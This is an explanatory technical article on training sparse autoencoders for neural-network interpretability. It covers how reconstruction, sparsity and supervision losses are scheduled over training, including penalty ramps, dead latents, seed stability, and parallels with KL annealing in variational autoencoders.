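# Staged training of sparse autoencoders: fitting reconstruction first and adding sparsity, supervision or independence losses later

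## Sparse autoencoders, their losses, and the schedules that combine them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a larger network, to break those activations into parts that a person can understand. It has a single hidden layer, usually much wider than its input, and only a few units of that layer are active for any one input. Training has to balance at least two conflicting aims, reproducing the activations accurately and using few active units. Some variants add further losses, such as one that ties particular units to concepts labelled in advance. The simplest protocol applies all the losses at full strength from the first step. Staged training holds at least one back, most often by fitting reconstruction first and adding sparsity, supervision or statistical independence later.

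SAEs address the problem that individual neurons are poor units of analysis, because many of them respond to several unrelated things. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) starts from one proposed explanation, superposition. Under this hypothesis, a network represents more features (properties of its input, such as "this is a legal citation") than it has neurons, and gives each feature a direction in activation space instead of its own neuron. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, so the feature directions must overlap, and they interfere little only when few features are active at once. If the hypothesis is right, it may be possible to recover the features by finding a large set of directions, called a dictionary, such that each activation vector is a sum of just a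 few of them.

### From activation to reconstruction

Let $x$ be an activation vector with $n$ entries. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model that much of this work uses, $n = 768$. The SAE has $m$ hidden units, or latents, and computes

$$z = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}.$$

The first equation is the encoder. Each row of $W_{enc}$ is a direction that one latent detects, and the activation rule $\sigma$ determines which latents stay on. The second equation is the decoder. Column $d_i$ of $W_{dec}$ is the direction that latent $i$ adds to the output, so the reconstruction is a weighted sum, $\hat{x} = b_{dec} + \sum_i z_i d_i$, and the columns together form the dictionary. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still uses this form, while Cunningham and colleagues force the encoder matrix to be the transpose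 of the decoder matrix, which halves the memory needed. Dictionary sizes vary far more. Some of Cunningham and colleagues' dictionaries have only twice as many latents as $x$ has entries, whereas Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained one with 16 million latents on GPT-4.

The reconstruction error is the squared distance $L_{rec} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2$. Minimising it alone does not keep the number of active latents small, and SAE designs differ mainly in what they add to limit that number.

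The oldest recipe for training SAEs on language models combines the ReLU rule, which sets negative values to zero, with an L1 penalty, so that the loss becomes $L_{rec} + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$. The penalty replaces the number of active latents, which has no useful gradient. But it depends on the size of each activation as well as its presence, so it shrinks all activations towards zero. Making every $z_i$ smaller and every decoder column $d_i$ longer can also lower the penalty without changing the output. To prevent this, practitioners fix the columns at length one, or multiply each activation in the penalty by the length of its column, as Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) does.

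TopK removes the penalty. Makhzani and Frey (2013), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the $k$ largest hidden values for each input and set the rest to zero, and Gao and colleagues applied this rule to large language models. The main loss is then $L_{rec}$ alone. BatchTopK instead fixes the average number of active latents over a batch, so individual inputs can use more or fewer. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (2025) distinguishes the "soft" sparsity of ReLU with L1 from the "hard" sparsity of TopK, which matters a lot for staging. Both kinds are still used. *Mind the Tail* (2026), for example, compares ReLU SAEs at two values of $\lambda$ with TopK and BatchTopK SAEs at $k = 16$ and $k = 32$ on the same vision model.

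JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold $\theta_i$. Values above the threshold pass through unchanged, and values below it become zero. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) pair it with the penalty $\lambda \lVert z \rVert_0$, where $\lVert z \rVert_0$ is the number of non-zero entries in $z$. This count is flat almost everywhere as a function of $\theta_i$, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and can't be used to train the threshold. They instead estimate the gradient of the *expected* loss, which is not flat, using the values that fall in a narrow window around the threshold.

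### What counts as a good SAE

L0 is the average number of latents active per input. For TopK it equals $k$ by construction, while under a penalty it is an outcome that one reaches by trying values of $\lambda$. Raw reconstruction error depends on the scale of the activations, and for that reason *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) relies on explained variance,

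$$EV = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert_2^2},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation. An SAE that always outputs the mean scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. Many papers give the fraction on the right instead, under the name of normalised error or variance unexplained. How sharply L0 and error trade off can be seen in Anthropic's runs on a one-layer transformer with 131,072 latents. Raising $\lambda$ from 2 to 10 cut L0 from about 100 to 20, and the normalised error rose from 0.031 to 0.131.

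A dead latent is one that stays inactive over a stated large number of inputs, and that number is a convention. Gao and colleagues set it at 10 million tokens, and Anthropic at 10 million samples. Rajamanoharan and colleagues use a rate, fewer than one activation per $10^7$ tokens, and measure it on 10,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, so a latent that fired once in that sample could still count as dead. For an SAE on a weather model, *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) sets the threshold at 5 million of the model's internal vectors. A percentage of dead latents therefore means little without its threshold. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die in runs without countermeasures, with substantially worse reconstruction. One suspected cause, which Anthropic's researchers describe in the Transformer Circuits Thread, is that the L1 penalty kills latents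 before they learn a useful direction.

None of these numbers measures whether the dictionary is good. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent ($k = 1$) could place a latent next to every possible activation and reconstruct perfectly while revealing no structure. "Dictionary quality" in the literature can mean several other things.

One way to evaluate a sparse autoencoder is to check whether its latents match known features. Gao and colleagues assembled 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as sentiment, and measured how well the best single latent predicts the label in each. The test takes little compute, but it assumes that the network represents the chosen properties.

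Another measure is interpretability. Cunningham and colleagues automate it by having a language model read text on which a latent fires, write a description, and then use that description to predict the latent's activations on other text. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. Descriptions that are too broad can still score well. Gao and colleagues cite a latent that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", where the explanation "fires on *stop*" gets a good score.

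A third is causal control. Cunningham and colleagues took sentences in which a model must identify who received an object, swapped in latent activations from a sentence with a different recipient, and counted how many latents they had to change before the model's output switched to that recipient. The fewer changes needed, the better the dictionary. Another test replaces the activation with its full reconstruction and measures how much worse the model predicts text, but the result still depends on the comparison used. The 16-million-latent SAE recovers 98.2% of GPT-4's performance on a scale where deleting the activation counts as zero. By Gao and colleagues' preferred comparison, however, the patched model predicts text only about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

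In the same experiments, a higher L0 made latents harder to explain by simple token patterns, but it improved the match to known features and narrowed the effect that removing one latent has on the output. These trends broke down when L0 came close to $n$. A schedule may therefore improve the dictionary by one of these measures and worsen it by another.

### Schedules as weights that change over time

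Every protocol considered here fits one expression. At training step $t$ the SAE minimises

$$L(t) = L_{rec} + \sum_i \lambda_i(t)\, L_i,$$

where each $L_i$ is an additional loss and $\lambda_i(t)$ its weight at that step. For a TopK SAE the number of active latents, $k(t)$, may change as well. A fully loaded example comes from Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AlignSAE*, who reserve some latents for labelled concepts. Their additional terms, with final weights, are an L1 penalty (0.001), a binding loss that makes the right reserved latent the most active one (1.0), a penalty on covariance between reserved and other latents (0.01), and a loss for predicting the answer to a question from the reserved latent (0.5).

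Loss weights from different papers are not directly comparable. Anthropic's default of $\lambda = 5$ multiplies a sum over latents, with activations rescaled to a standard length, while the aircraft SAE's $\lambda = 0.01$ multiplies a mean over its 8,192 latents. The shape of $\lambda_i(t)$ over training can be compared across papers, and the schedules in the field take five shapes.

| Schedule | Rule | At the first step | At the last step |
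|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | $\lambda_i(t) = \lambda_i$ throughout | full weight | full weight |
| Ramp | $\lambda_i(t) = \lambda_i \cdot \min(1,\ t/T)$ | zero | full weight |
| Hard switch | $\lambda_i(t) = 0$ before step $T$, then $\lambda_i$ | zero | full weight |
| k-annealing | $k(t)$ falls from $k_0$ to the target $k$ | loose limit | target limit |
| Removal | $\lambda_i(t) = \lambda_i$ before step $T$, then 0 | full weight | zero |

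Gao and colleagues used two of these schedules for their ReLU baselines. On GPT-2 they kept the L1 weight fixed and periodically re-initialised dead latents; on GPT-4 they replaced the re-initialisation with a ramp in the L1 weight over the first 5% of training. Yang and colleagues use a hard switch, with 100 epochs (passes through the data) of what they call reconstruction-only training and then 500 epochs with every loss active. The k-annealing schedule is the oldest. Makhzani and Frey, aiming for $k = 15$ on images of handwritten digits, started at $k = 100$, lowered it linearly to 15 over the first half of the epochs and held it there for the second half. A removal schedule starts with the sparsity penalty and later drops it, usually to correct the shrinkage that an L1 penalty causes. Wright and Sharkey proposed in 2024 to fine-tune a scale factor for each latent after the main training,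 which makes sense only once the penalty no longer pushes the activations back down.

A schedule can combine a delayed start with a gradual increase. *Semi-Unified Sparse Dictionary Learning with Learnable Top-K LISTA and FISTA Encoders* (2025), which presents a method closely related to SAEs, gives the supervised losses zero weight during a first phase and then raises their weight linearly. A pipeline with two stages is not always staged training in this sense. *SPG* (2026), which detects anomalies in images, trains a TopK SAE on reconstruction and then freezes its encoder and dictionary before the second stage, so the later losses cannot change the dictionary.

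### Three things called "warm-up"

The word causes real confusion in this literature, because it names three different interventions. A learning-rate warm-up changes the size of the optimiser's steps. With plain gradient descent, the parameters move at each step by

$$-\eta(t)\,\Big(\nabla L_{rec} + \sum_i \lambda_i(t)\, \nabla L_i\Big),$$

and a small early learning rate $\eta(t)$ scales the whole bracket down without changing the balance inside it. The losses are all present from the start, so this is still joint training. A ramp of a loss weight acts inside the bracket. It changes the balance between the losses and with it the direction of the step. The Adam optimiser, which most SAE recipes use, largely cancels the overall scale of the gradient, so under Adam the distinction is if anything sharper.

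Many recipes warm up both the learning rate and the sparsity weight $\lambda$. Rajamanoharan and colleagues raise the learning rate over the first 1,000 steps and, for every SAE type except TopK, raise $\lambda$ over the first 10,000. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) lists a learning-rate warm-up of 1,000 steps and a "sparsity warmup" of 5,000. In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the learning rate rises for 500 steps and $\lambda$ rises until training ends. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) likewise use "warmup" for an increase in the sparsity weight over the entire run. The same number of warm-up steps can also be a very different share of training. Ten thousand steps is 5% of Anthropic's default run of 2024, but only about 0.5% of the 8-billion-token runs in *Jumping Ahead*.

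The third use of "warm-up" refers to a separate initial stage. In the dictionary-learning method with ramped supervision, the "warm-up phase" has no supervised loss. It is described as "reconstruction-only", meaning unsupervised, but its objective still includes an L1 penalty and a hard limit of $K$ non-zero entries, so sparsity is enforced throughout.

### What a reconstruction-only stage leaves in place

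Even when reconstruction error really is the only loss, the phrase describes two very different situations, depending on the activation rule.

Take a ReLU SAE with every $\lambda_i = 0$ and at least $2n$ latents. Choose any $n$ mutually perpendicular directions $e_1, \dots, e_n$ of length one, and give each of them two latents, one that detects $e_j$ and one that detects $-e_j$. Because $\text{ReLU}(a) - \text{ReLU}(-a) = a$ for every number $a$, the decoder can rebuild the input exactly:

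$$\sum_j \big[\text{ReLU}(e_j \cdot x) - \text{ReLU}(-e_j \cdot x)\big]\, e_j = x.$$

The error is zero. One latent of each pair is active for almost any input, so L0 equals $n$, or 768 for GPT-2 small, where a usable SAE has an L0 in the tens or low hundreds. Any other set of perpendicular directions would have the same loss, whether or not the directions match features, so a long stage of this kind could end with a dictionary that reconstructs perfectly but whose directions don't match features. Gradient descent from a random start may not reach this particular solution, but the objective does not penalize it. The experiment on sentence recipients provides some evidence for this concern. Cunningham and colleagues found that sparse dictionaries needed fewer changes than principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions of greatest variance, but a dictionary trained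 with no sparsity penalty did not have this advantage. They evaluated that dictionary only as a finished product, not as a starting point for a later sparse stage.

A TopK SAE with $k = 32$ cannot use the trick, because it can use only 32 directions for each input. Reconstruction error alone pushes it to learn directions that work well in small combinations. For such an SAE, reconstruction-only training is ordinary, complete training, and it counts as a stage only when something else follows, such as a supervised loss. The constraint weakens as $k$ grows. Gao and colleagues note that reconstruction becomes trivial when $k$ approaches $n$, so k-annealing from a high enough $k$ begins close to the unconstrained ReLU case.

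JumpReLU is closer to ReLU, because its thresholds don't cap the number of active latents. In Rajamanoharan and colleagues' version, the sparsity penalty trains only the thresholds, and reconstruction error alone trains all other parameters throughout. Setting $\lambda = 0$ for a while would therefore leave nothing pushing the thresholds, which start at 0.001, towards sparsity.

The difference matters for *AlignSAE*, which uses a ReLU encoder. Yang and colleagues write in their main text that the first stage trains on reconstruction and sparsity, but in their appendix that only the reconstruction loss is active. If the main text is correct, the SAE has already been under some pressure towards a sparse code when the supervised losses are added. If the appendix is correct, it trains for 100 epochs without that pressure, and the L1 penalty and supervised losses are then added together.

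## Why the order of the losses might matter

The argument for fitting reconstruction first starts with the SAE's non-convex objective, which means that gradient descent can finish in different places depending on its starting point and route. At the start, the dictionary points in random directions, so the gradients of a sparsity penalty or a label loss carry little information. A latent that those gradients push to zero stops receiving gradient and cannot recover. Constraints should therefore wait until the dictionary has taken shape. Yang and colleagues make this argument for concept supervision, writing that it leads to "degenerate minima" if applied strongly before the representation has stabilised. Each step is partly right, but together they are not enough to establish the conclusion.

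### How far the path decides the endpoint

The reconstruction multiplies decoder weights by activations, so its squared error is not convex in both factors together. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the loss when features are so rare that they mostly occur one at a time. As long as each latent keeps responding to the same features, the loss is convex in either the encoder or the decoder when the other is held fixed. Such a loss can have partial minima, which are points where changing only the encoder or only the decoder cannot reduce the loss.

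The smallest example from Tang and colleagues has two features, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and two latents, of which only the larger may be active. Suppose the first latent responds to both features with activation 1 and has the decoder column $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, while all weights of the second latent are zero. The output is then $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ for either feature, and the squared error is $\tfrac12$ for each, or 1 in total. One latent per feature would give an error of 0. But every gradient is zero at the first solution, because moving the column towards one feature raises the error on the other at the same rate, and the second latent is dead. Tang and colleagues prove that a partial minimum exists for every achievable way of dividing the features among latents in which some latent gets two or more. The theorem does not show how likely training is to stop at such a minimum. It concerns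 reconstruction error alone, so postponing the other losses does not remove these minima.

Researchers have measured how much endpoints vary in practice by training SAEs with different random seeds. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on one layer of Meta's language model Llama 3 8B and changed only the seed that sets the initial weights. Only 30% of the features appeared across seeds. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, compared up to 96 SAEs trained on GPT-2 with the same data in the same order. They count a latent as reappearing in another run if that run has a decoder direction whose cosine with the latent's own decoder direction is at least 0.7. A latent is stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it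 reappears in at most 5%.

| SAE on GPT-2, layer 7 | L0 | Explained variance | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |

The starting point clearly affects the result, though it has the least effect on ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, the SAEs for which people most often ramp the penalty. Unstable latents also contribute less to reconstruction than stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off a random set of stable latents and, in a separate run, four times as many unstable ones, and found that losing the stable set harmed reconstruction far more. Longer training helps only up to a point, since about 8% of latents in the main TopK setting were still unstable after 10 billion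 tokens.

Seed experiments vary the initialization and keep the training schedule fixed. The schedule could still matter for ReLU SAEs, even though they are stable across seeds, because it could lead every seed to the same mediocre dictionary. The instability of TopK SAEs across seeds also does not imply that some schedule would reliably produce a better dictionary.

### What an early penalty does to a random direction

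Take a single latent with decoder direction $d$ of length one and activation $f \ge 0$. With an L1 penalty, its loss on an input $x$ is

$$\lVert x - f d\rVert^2 + \lambda f = \lVert x\rVert^2 - 2f\,(x\cdot d) + f^2 + \lambda f .$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $f$ to zero gives the best activation,

$$f^* = \max\!\big(0,\; x\cdot d - \lambda/2\big).$$

The latent is worth using only where $x\cdot d$ exceeds $\lambda/2$. If $d$ is random and $x$ has length $\sqrt{768} \approx 27.7$, the length of a GPT-2 small activation whose entries have a typical size of 1, then $x\cdot d$ is approximately normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Without a penalty, the latent is worth using on about half of all inputs. With $\lambda = 5$, Anthropic's default, $x\cdot d$ has to exceed 2.5, which happens on about 0.6% of inputs.

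Once training has turned $d$ to a cosine of 0.9 with $x$, the product $x\cdot d$ is about 24.9 and $f^*$ is about 22.4. The same penalty now reduces the activation by a tenth and cannot switch the latent off. This is the best argument for a delay, because a fixed $\lambda$ shrinks the activation of an untrained latent by a much larger fraction than that of a trained one. The penalty's derivative with respect to $f$ is also $\lambda$ wherever the latent is active, regardless of the direction of $d$, so it provides no information about which way to turn a random latent.

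The calculation simplifies by treating one latent alone, without others that could also help reconstruct $x$, and by assuming that the encoder can produce $f^*$ exactly. A real encoder applies a linear map and a ReLU, so with a zero bias a new latent starts active on about half of the inputs, whatever $\lambda$ is. Training then lowers that share over many steps, and $d$ may learn something useful in the meantime.

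A latent that is active on 0.6% of tokens is also far from dead. Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable latents in their trained TopK SAEs were active on 0.44% of tokens on average, and unstable ones on 0.18%. Over 10 million tokens, a latent with a rate of 0.6% is active about 60,000 times. On these numbers, a random latent still gets chances to learn under the penalty, though they are about 80 times rarer.

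The penalty is most likely to kill latents that learn late, after others have explained most of the variance. Suppose the other latents already explain 80% of the variance, and hold their activations fixed. The remaining error vector $r$ has length about 12.4, and $r\cdot d$ has a standard deviation of only 0.45. The threshold of 2.5 is now 5.6 standard deviations away, and $r\cdot d$ passes it on roughly one input in 90 million. A latent whose direction is still random at that stage is dead by any of the usual conventions, whereas without the penalty it would still be worth using on half of the inputs. Delaying the penalty helps these latents only if they find a direction before $\lambda$ reaches full weight, because the delay doesn't change the final threshold.

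### Whether early label gradients are noise

Labels carry information about direction, so delaying them needs a separate argument. *Semi-Unified Sparse Dictionary Learning with Learnable Top-K LISTA and FISTA Encoders* gives one for a method that updates four things in turn: the sparse codes, the dictionary, a classifier, and a matrix that ties each class to its own dictionary entries. It argues that these four do not fit together early in training, so supervision amplifies noise and each update passes its errors to the next. The codes then fit the training labels and lose structure that would generalise. The method uses no labels for the first two iterations and ramps up supervision over the next three, out of at most 30. The paper reports no run without this delay and ramp, so its explanation is plausible but untested.

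The noise argument applies only partly to an SAE with concept slots. Yang and colleagues' binding loss is a cross-entropy over the slots. Its derivative with respect to the activation of slot $j$ is $p_j - y_j$, where $p_j$ is the slot's softmax share and $y_j$ is 1 for the correct slot and 0 for the others. While the slot is active, its encoder row receives the gradient $(p_j - y_j)\,x$. This is the same gradient as in an ordinary linear classifier, which learns from random weights without trouble. The state of the dictionary does not appear in the expression. However, the ReLU blocks the gradient to inactive slots, so a correct slot that is inactive gets no correction. The noise argument applies better to the loss that predicts answers from the slots, because its gradient passes through a second untrained network. In Yang and colleagues' ablation, concept binding works about as well without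 the first stage, but reconstruction and sparsity get worse.

Tang and colleagues' feature anchoring is another reason to doubt a general rule. It adds a loss term of constant weight that pulls some latents towards known feature directions. On synthetic data with 1,000 known features, it raised recovery of the unanchored features from 84.9% to 87.6% for a TopK SAE and from 84.8% to 89.4% for a BatchTopK SAE. The gains are modest, and the anchors were the true directions, which are not available in real applications. Still, the added term helped without being delayed or phased in.

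*DeepCoder* (2017), a system that estimates the intensity of facial muscle movements from images, reverses the order. Its designers had the same worry about an unformed representation, but responded by supervising early. The label loss is strong at the start, to steer the latent variables towards useful distinctions, and fades as training stabilises.

### Why an inactive latent stays inactive

A ReLU latent does not learn from inputs on which it is zero. For one input, the gradient for decoder column $d_i$ is $-2 z_i (x - \hat{x})$, which is zero when $z_i = 0$. The gradient for the encoder row is also zero, because it passes through the ReLU, whose slope is zero for negative values. The studied network is frozen, so its activations do not change during training. The weights of a latent that is off for every input in the data therefore stop changing, apart from a brief drift due to the optimiser's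 momentum. If the latent is on for even a few inputs, it continues to learn from those.

Latents can also get stuck in TopK autoencoders. According to Makhzani and Frey, when $k$ is small from the start, the algorithm assigns individual hidden units to groups of training images in the first few epochs, much as k-means clustering does. Later epochs select and strengthen the same units without adjusting the rest. No penalty or label is involved, so reconstruction-only training can also kill latents when the architecture tightly limits how many can be active. However, a TopK latent that isn't selected is somewhat less stuck than a dead ReLU latent. Its value before selection may be well above zero, and it can enter the top $k$ if the values of the latents ahead of it fall.

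This part of the argument is sound, but it applies to any early pressure that turns latents off, whether it comes from a loss or from the activation rule. It also depends on dead latents staying dead, so there is much less reason to delay that pressure when the training recipe revives them.

### Reconstruction does not single out the right directions

The main objection to fitting reconstruction first follows from the paired ReLU latents described earlier, which reach zero error along *any* set of perpendicular axes. A two-dimensional example shows what a penalty adds. Let the true features lie along the horizontal and vertical axes, and let the input be $x = (3,0)$, so that only the horizontal feature is present.

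For the input $(3,0)$, if the latents lie along the true axes, one latent is active at 3 and the L1 penalty is 3. If the latents are rotated by 45 degrees, two are active, each at $3/\sqrt{2} \approx 2.12$, and the penalty is about 4.24. Both sets reconstruct the input exactly, so only the penalty distinguishes them, and it is lower for the true features. The penalty's gradient is not useful for training a single random latent, but it can be the only gradient that separates good latents from bad ones when they jointly reconstruct well, and a schedule that removes the penalty loses this information.

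In a model trained on synthetic data with four known feature directions, Tang and colleagues found that the loss fell to about zero even though the encoder directions matched none of the four. The decoder had rotated to compensate. According to their theory, this happens because zero loss requires only that the output reconstruct each feature correctly, and many pairs of encoder and decoder can do that when there are more latents than features.

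A ReLU reconstruction-only stage can therefore supply live latents and a sensible scale for the weights without supplying the right features. Whether this does lasting harm depends on whether the later penalty can correct the features. In the two-dimensional example, it can. At a rotation of $\theta$ between 0 and 45 degrees, the L1 penalty is $3(\cos\theta + \sin\theta)$, which falls steadily as $\theta$ shrinks, so gradient descent can reach the true axes from any rotation except exactly 45 degrees. A real dictionary has to represent more features than there are dimensions, and gradient descent may get stuck in partial minima before it reaches the right features. Neither the example nor the theorem shows how often this happens. The example also doesn't support putting sparsity first, although some sparse-coding methods do start with a heavy penalty and lower it.

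### What survives for TopK

The objection is much weaker for a TopK SAE. In the earlier example, $x = (3,0)$, suppose only one latent can be active. Latents along the true axes then give an error of 0, while in the rotated arrangement the best single latent has an activation of 2.12 and leaves a squared error of 4.5. Reconstruction error alone now distinguishes the two arrangements, because the limit on active latents penalizes the rotated one, as the L1 penalty did before.

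Tang and colleagues' larger benchmark gives a similar result. It has 1,000 features in 768 dimensions, each absent from at least 99% of inputs, and the SAEs have 16,000 latents. The average cosine between a feature and its closest encoder direction was 0.983 in the TopK SAE and 0.205 in the ReLU SAE, the latter little better than the roughly 0.15 expected from 16,000 random directions. A ReLU SAE's result depends on its penalty weight, so the size of the gap should not be taken too literally.

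The argument about early penalties also does not apply to TopK, which has no sparsity penalty to postpone. Latents can still die through competition, and k-annealing addresses that risk. But if two latents may be active in the example above, both arrangements again reconstruct perfectly. In Gerasimov and colleagues' runs, the share of unstable latents rose from 5.3% at $k = 32$ to 11.8% at $k = 80$. Each run kept $k$ fixed, so these figures do not measure annealing, but they suggest that with a large initial $k$, more latents take part in learning but the data determine their directions less firmly.

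Even with a small $k$, SAEs trained from different seeds can learn different latents. Gerasimov and colleagues built 32-dimensional synthetic data from 100 features, 80 pointing in general directions and 20 lying in one shared plane. Each input was the sum of eight features. TopK SAEs with different seeds found the 80 general features almost every time, but a latent for one of the other 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. A few latents can reconstruct any point in a plane without matching the features that produced it. In GPT-2, too, the unstable latents occupy a lower-dimensional region that recurs across seeds, although the individual directions in it do not. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that this need not explain every unstable latent.

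The case for a second stage is more promising when several sets of directions reconstruct about equally well, because a later concept loss could select one of them with little increase in reconstruction error. This is a reason to add supervision, but it would apply equally if the supervision were present from the first step.

### The older parallel in variational autoencoders

People phased in constraints to keep latent variables in use before there were SAEs for language models. A variational autoencoder (VAE) encodes each input as a probability distribution over latent variables and reconstructs the input from a random sample of it. Its loss adds the reconstruction error to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the input's distribution is from a fixed distribution called the prior. If the KL term is zero for every input, all inputs have the same distribution and the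 latent variables carry no information about them.

Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015), in *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, found that a decoder trained on text usually learned to ignore the latent variables. It predicted each word from those variables and the preceding words, and the preceding words were nearly enough on their own. Almost no gradient then reached the encoder. To prevent this, they started the weight of the KL term at zero and raised it gradually to 1. The KL value rose sharply at first, fell as the weight increased, and then slowly rose again. They also hid some of the preceding words from the decoder. Even with both measures, the KL term on a standard text corpus was only 2, compared with a reconstruction loss of 99. It rose to 15 when they withheld the preceding words altogether, which suggests that the strength of the decoder mattered at least as much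 as the schedule.

Sønderby, Raiko and colleagues (2016), in *Ladder Variational Autoencoders*, studied a case closer to dead latents. In VAEs for images with several layers of latent variables, many units collapsed to the prior before learning anything and stayed inactive for the rest of training. The researchers began with reconstruction error only and raised the KL weight linearly, over the first 200 of 2,000 epochs on handwritten digits. More units were active early on, and training later pruned some of them. In a controlled test on a dataset of handwritten characters, with batch normalisation (a standard rescaling of internal values) in both arms, the benefit of the ramp grew with depth. Test log-likelihood improved from −105.62 to −104.51 with one layer of latent variables and from −105.45 to −102.48 with five.

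Later work on text has parallels to the objections above. In *Natural Language Generation with Neural Variational Models* (2018), a VAE with a constant KL weight of only 0.001 reconstructed sentences well but had a poorly organised latent space, much as an SAE without sparsity pressure can reconstruct well from arbitrary directions. *Stochastic Wasserstein Autoencoder for Probabilistic Sentence Generation* (2018) describes how Xu and Durrett avoided the ramp by fixing the spread of each input's distribution, which made the KL term constant, so it did not need to be phased in. TopK similarly replaces the sparsity penalty in SAEs with a fixed limit.

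The parallel does not extend to the cause that Bowman and colleagues identified. An SAE decoder is linear, and its only input is the latents. If all of them are off, it outputs the same vector $b_{dec}$ every time and explains none of the variance, so it cannot do without the latents as a group. Individual latents can still die, which makes Sønderby and colleagues' result the closer precedent, though the mechanisms differ. They suspected that collapsed units were trapped in a local minimum or at a saddle point, while a dead ReLU latent receives a gradient of exactly zero.

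The two fields also measure success differently. At a KL weight of 1, the VAE loss is a bound on the likelihood of the data, so the ramp ends at an objective with a theoretical justification, and Sønderby and colleagues could use that bound to judge the ramp. No value of $\lambda$ has a similar justification for an SAE. A VAE also counts as better if it assigns higher likelihood to new data, even if no one can interpret its individual units. The VAE experiments therefore support a ramp as a way to keep latent variables in use, but they did not test whether those variables match separate features of the data.

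## Raising the sparsity penalty gradually

The commonest form of staging for SAEs is a linear ramp of the sparsity weight, the same device that Sønderby and colleagues used for the KL term in VAEs. The weight reaches its final value at step $T$:

$$\lambda(t) = \lambda_{final} \cdot \min(1,\ t/T).$$

In the defaults Anthropic published in April 2024, $\lambda_{final}$ is 5 and the run lasts 200,000 steps. $T$ is 5% of the run, or 10,000 steps, so the weight grows by 0.0005 per step.

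The table uses the earlier calculation for a latent with a random direction to show this effect. It gives the share of inputs on which such a latent is worth using, before the other latents have explained any of the variance and after they have explained 80% of it.

| Step | $\lambda$ | Nothing explained yet | 80% explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 2,500 | 1.25 | 27% | 8% |
| 5,000 | 2.5 | 11% | 0.26% |
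| 7,500 | 3.75 | 3% | 1 in 73,000 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 0.6% | 1 in 90 million |

Under a constant $\lambda$ of 5, the bottom row would apply from the first step. With the ramp, a latent moves down the table as $\lambda$ rises and to the right as the other latents learn. At 4,096 activation vectors per step, the ramp covers 41 million vectors, about four times the 10 million after which Anthropic counts a silent latent as dead. A latent that still points in a random direction at step 7,500, with 80% of the variance explained, would be worth using on about 140 of 10 million inputs, and by step 10,000 on none. The ramp therefore gives slow latents a few thousand extra steps to learn, and the remaining 95% of the run is ordinary joint training.

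### Where the 5% ramp came from

In February 2024, Anthropic's researchers reported that most latents in their very wide SAEs fired extremely rarely and had no obvious interpretation. These latents had decoder directions indistinguishable from random ones, and their encoder directions were nearly parallel to each other. The researchers thought the latents had never learned a useful decoder direction, so whenever they fired, the gradient pushed their activations down. The decoder directions would be random if the sparsity penalty had silenced these latents early in training, but also if something else had, such as too large a learning rate.

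The ramp then appeared as one part of a larger overhaul. In March 2024, Anthropic reported that changes including bug fixes had made several of its earlier training improvements unnecessary. With the April recipe that followed, fewer than 1% of latents were dead at the end of training, without resampling (periodically re-initialising dead latents). The earlier set-up had often produced many dead or nearly identical latents in wide SAEs.

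This result can't be credited to the ramp. Anthropic's researchers thought the most important change was weighting each activation in the penalty by the length of its decoder column. The recipe also starts the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, clips large gradients and lowers the learning rate to zero over the last 20% of training. The researchers write that they had not measured the effect of every decision by ablation, which means removing one component at a time. They preferred changes that consistently lowered the training loss by at least 1%, or that simplified the set-up at about equal loss. Neither criterion measures whether the latents are interpretable.

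A software bug provides some evidence that the start of training matters. Anthropic had been using "ghost grads", an extra loss that gives dead latents a gradient. The bug marked every latent as dead for the first steps of training, so the extra loss briefly applied to all of them. Fixing the bug made the training loss worse. However, the bug added a loss early in training, whereas a ramp holds back the sparsity penalty. The benefit of ghost grads was also clear only on one-layer models, and initial experiments on larger models showed little difference.

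### What happened when others adopted it

Gao and colleagues' baselines don't isolate the effect of the ramp, because their GPT-4 and GPT-2 runs differ in other ways too. The GPT-4 runs used the ramp, while the GPT-2 runs instead resampled dead latents four times. For GPT-4, they also stopped fixing the decoder columns at length one and added the column length to the penalty, which is the change that Anthropic considered most important.

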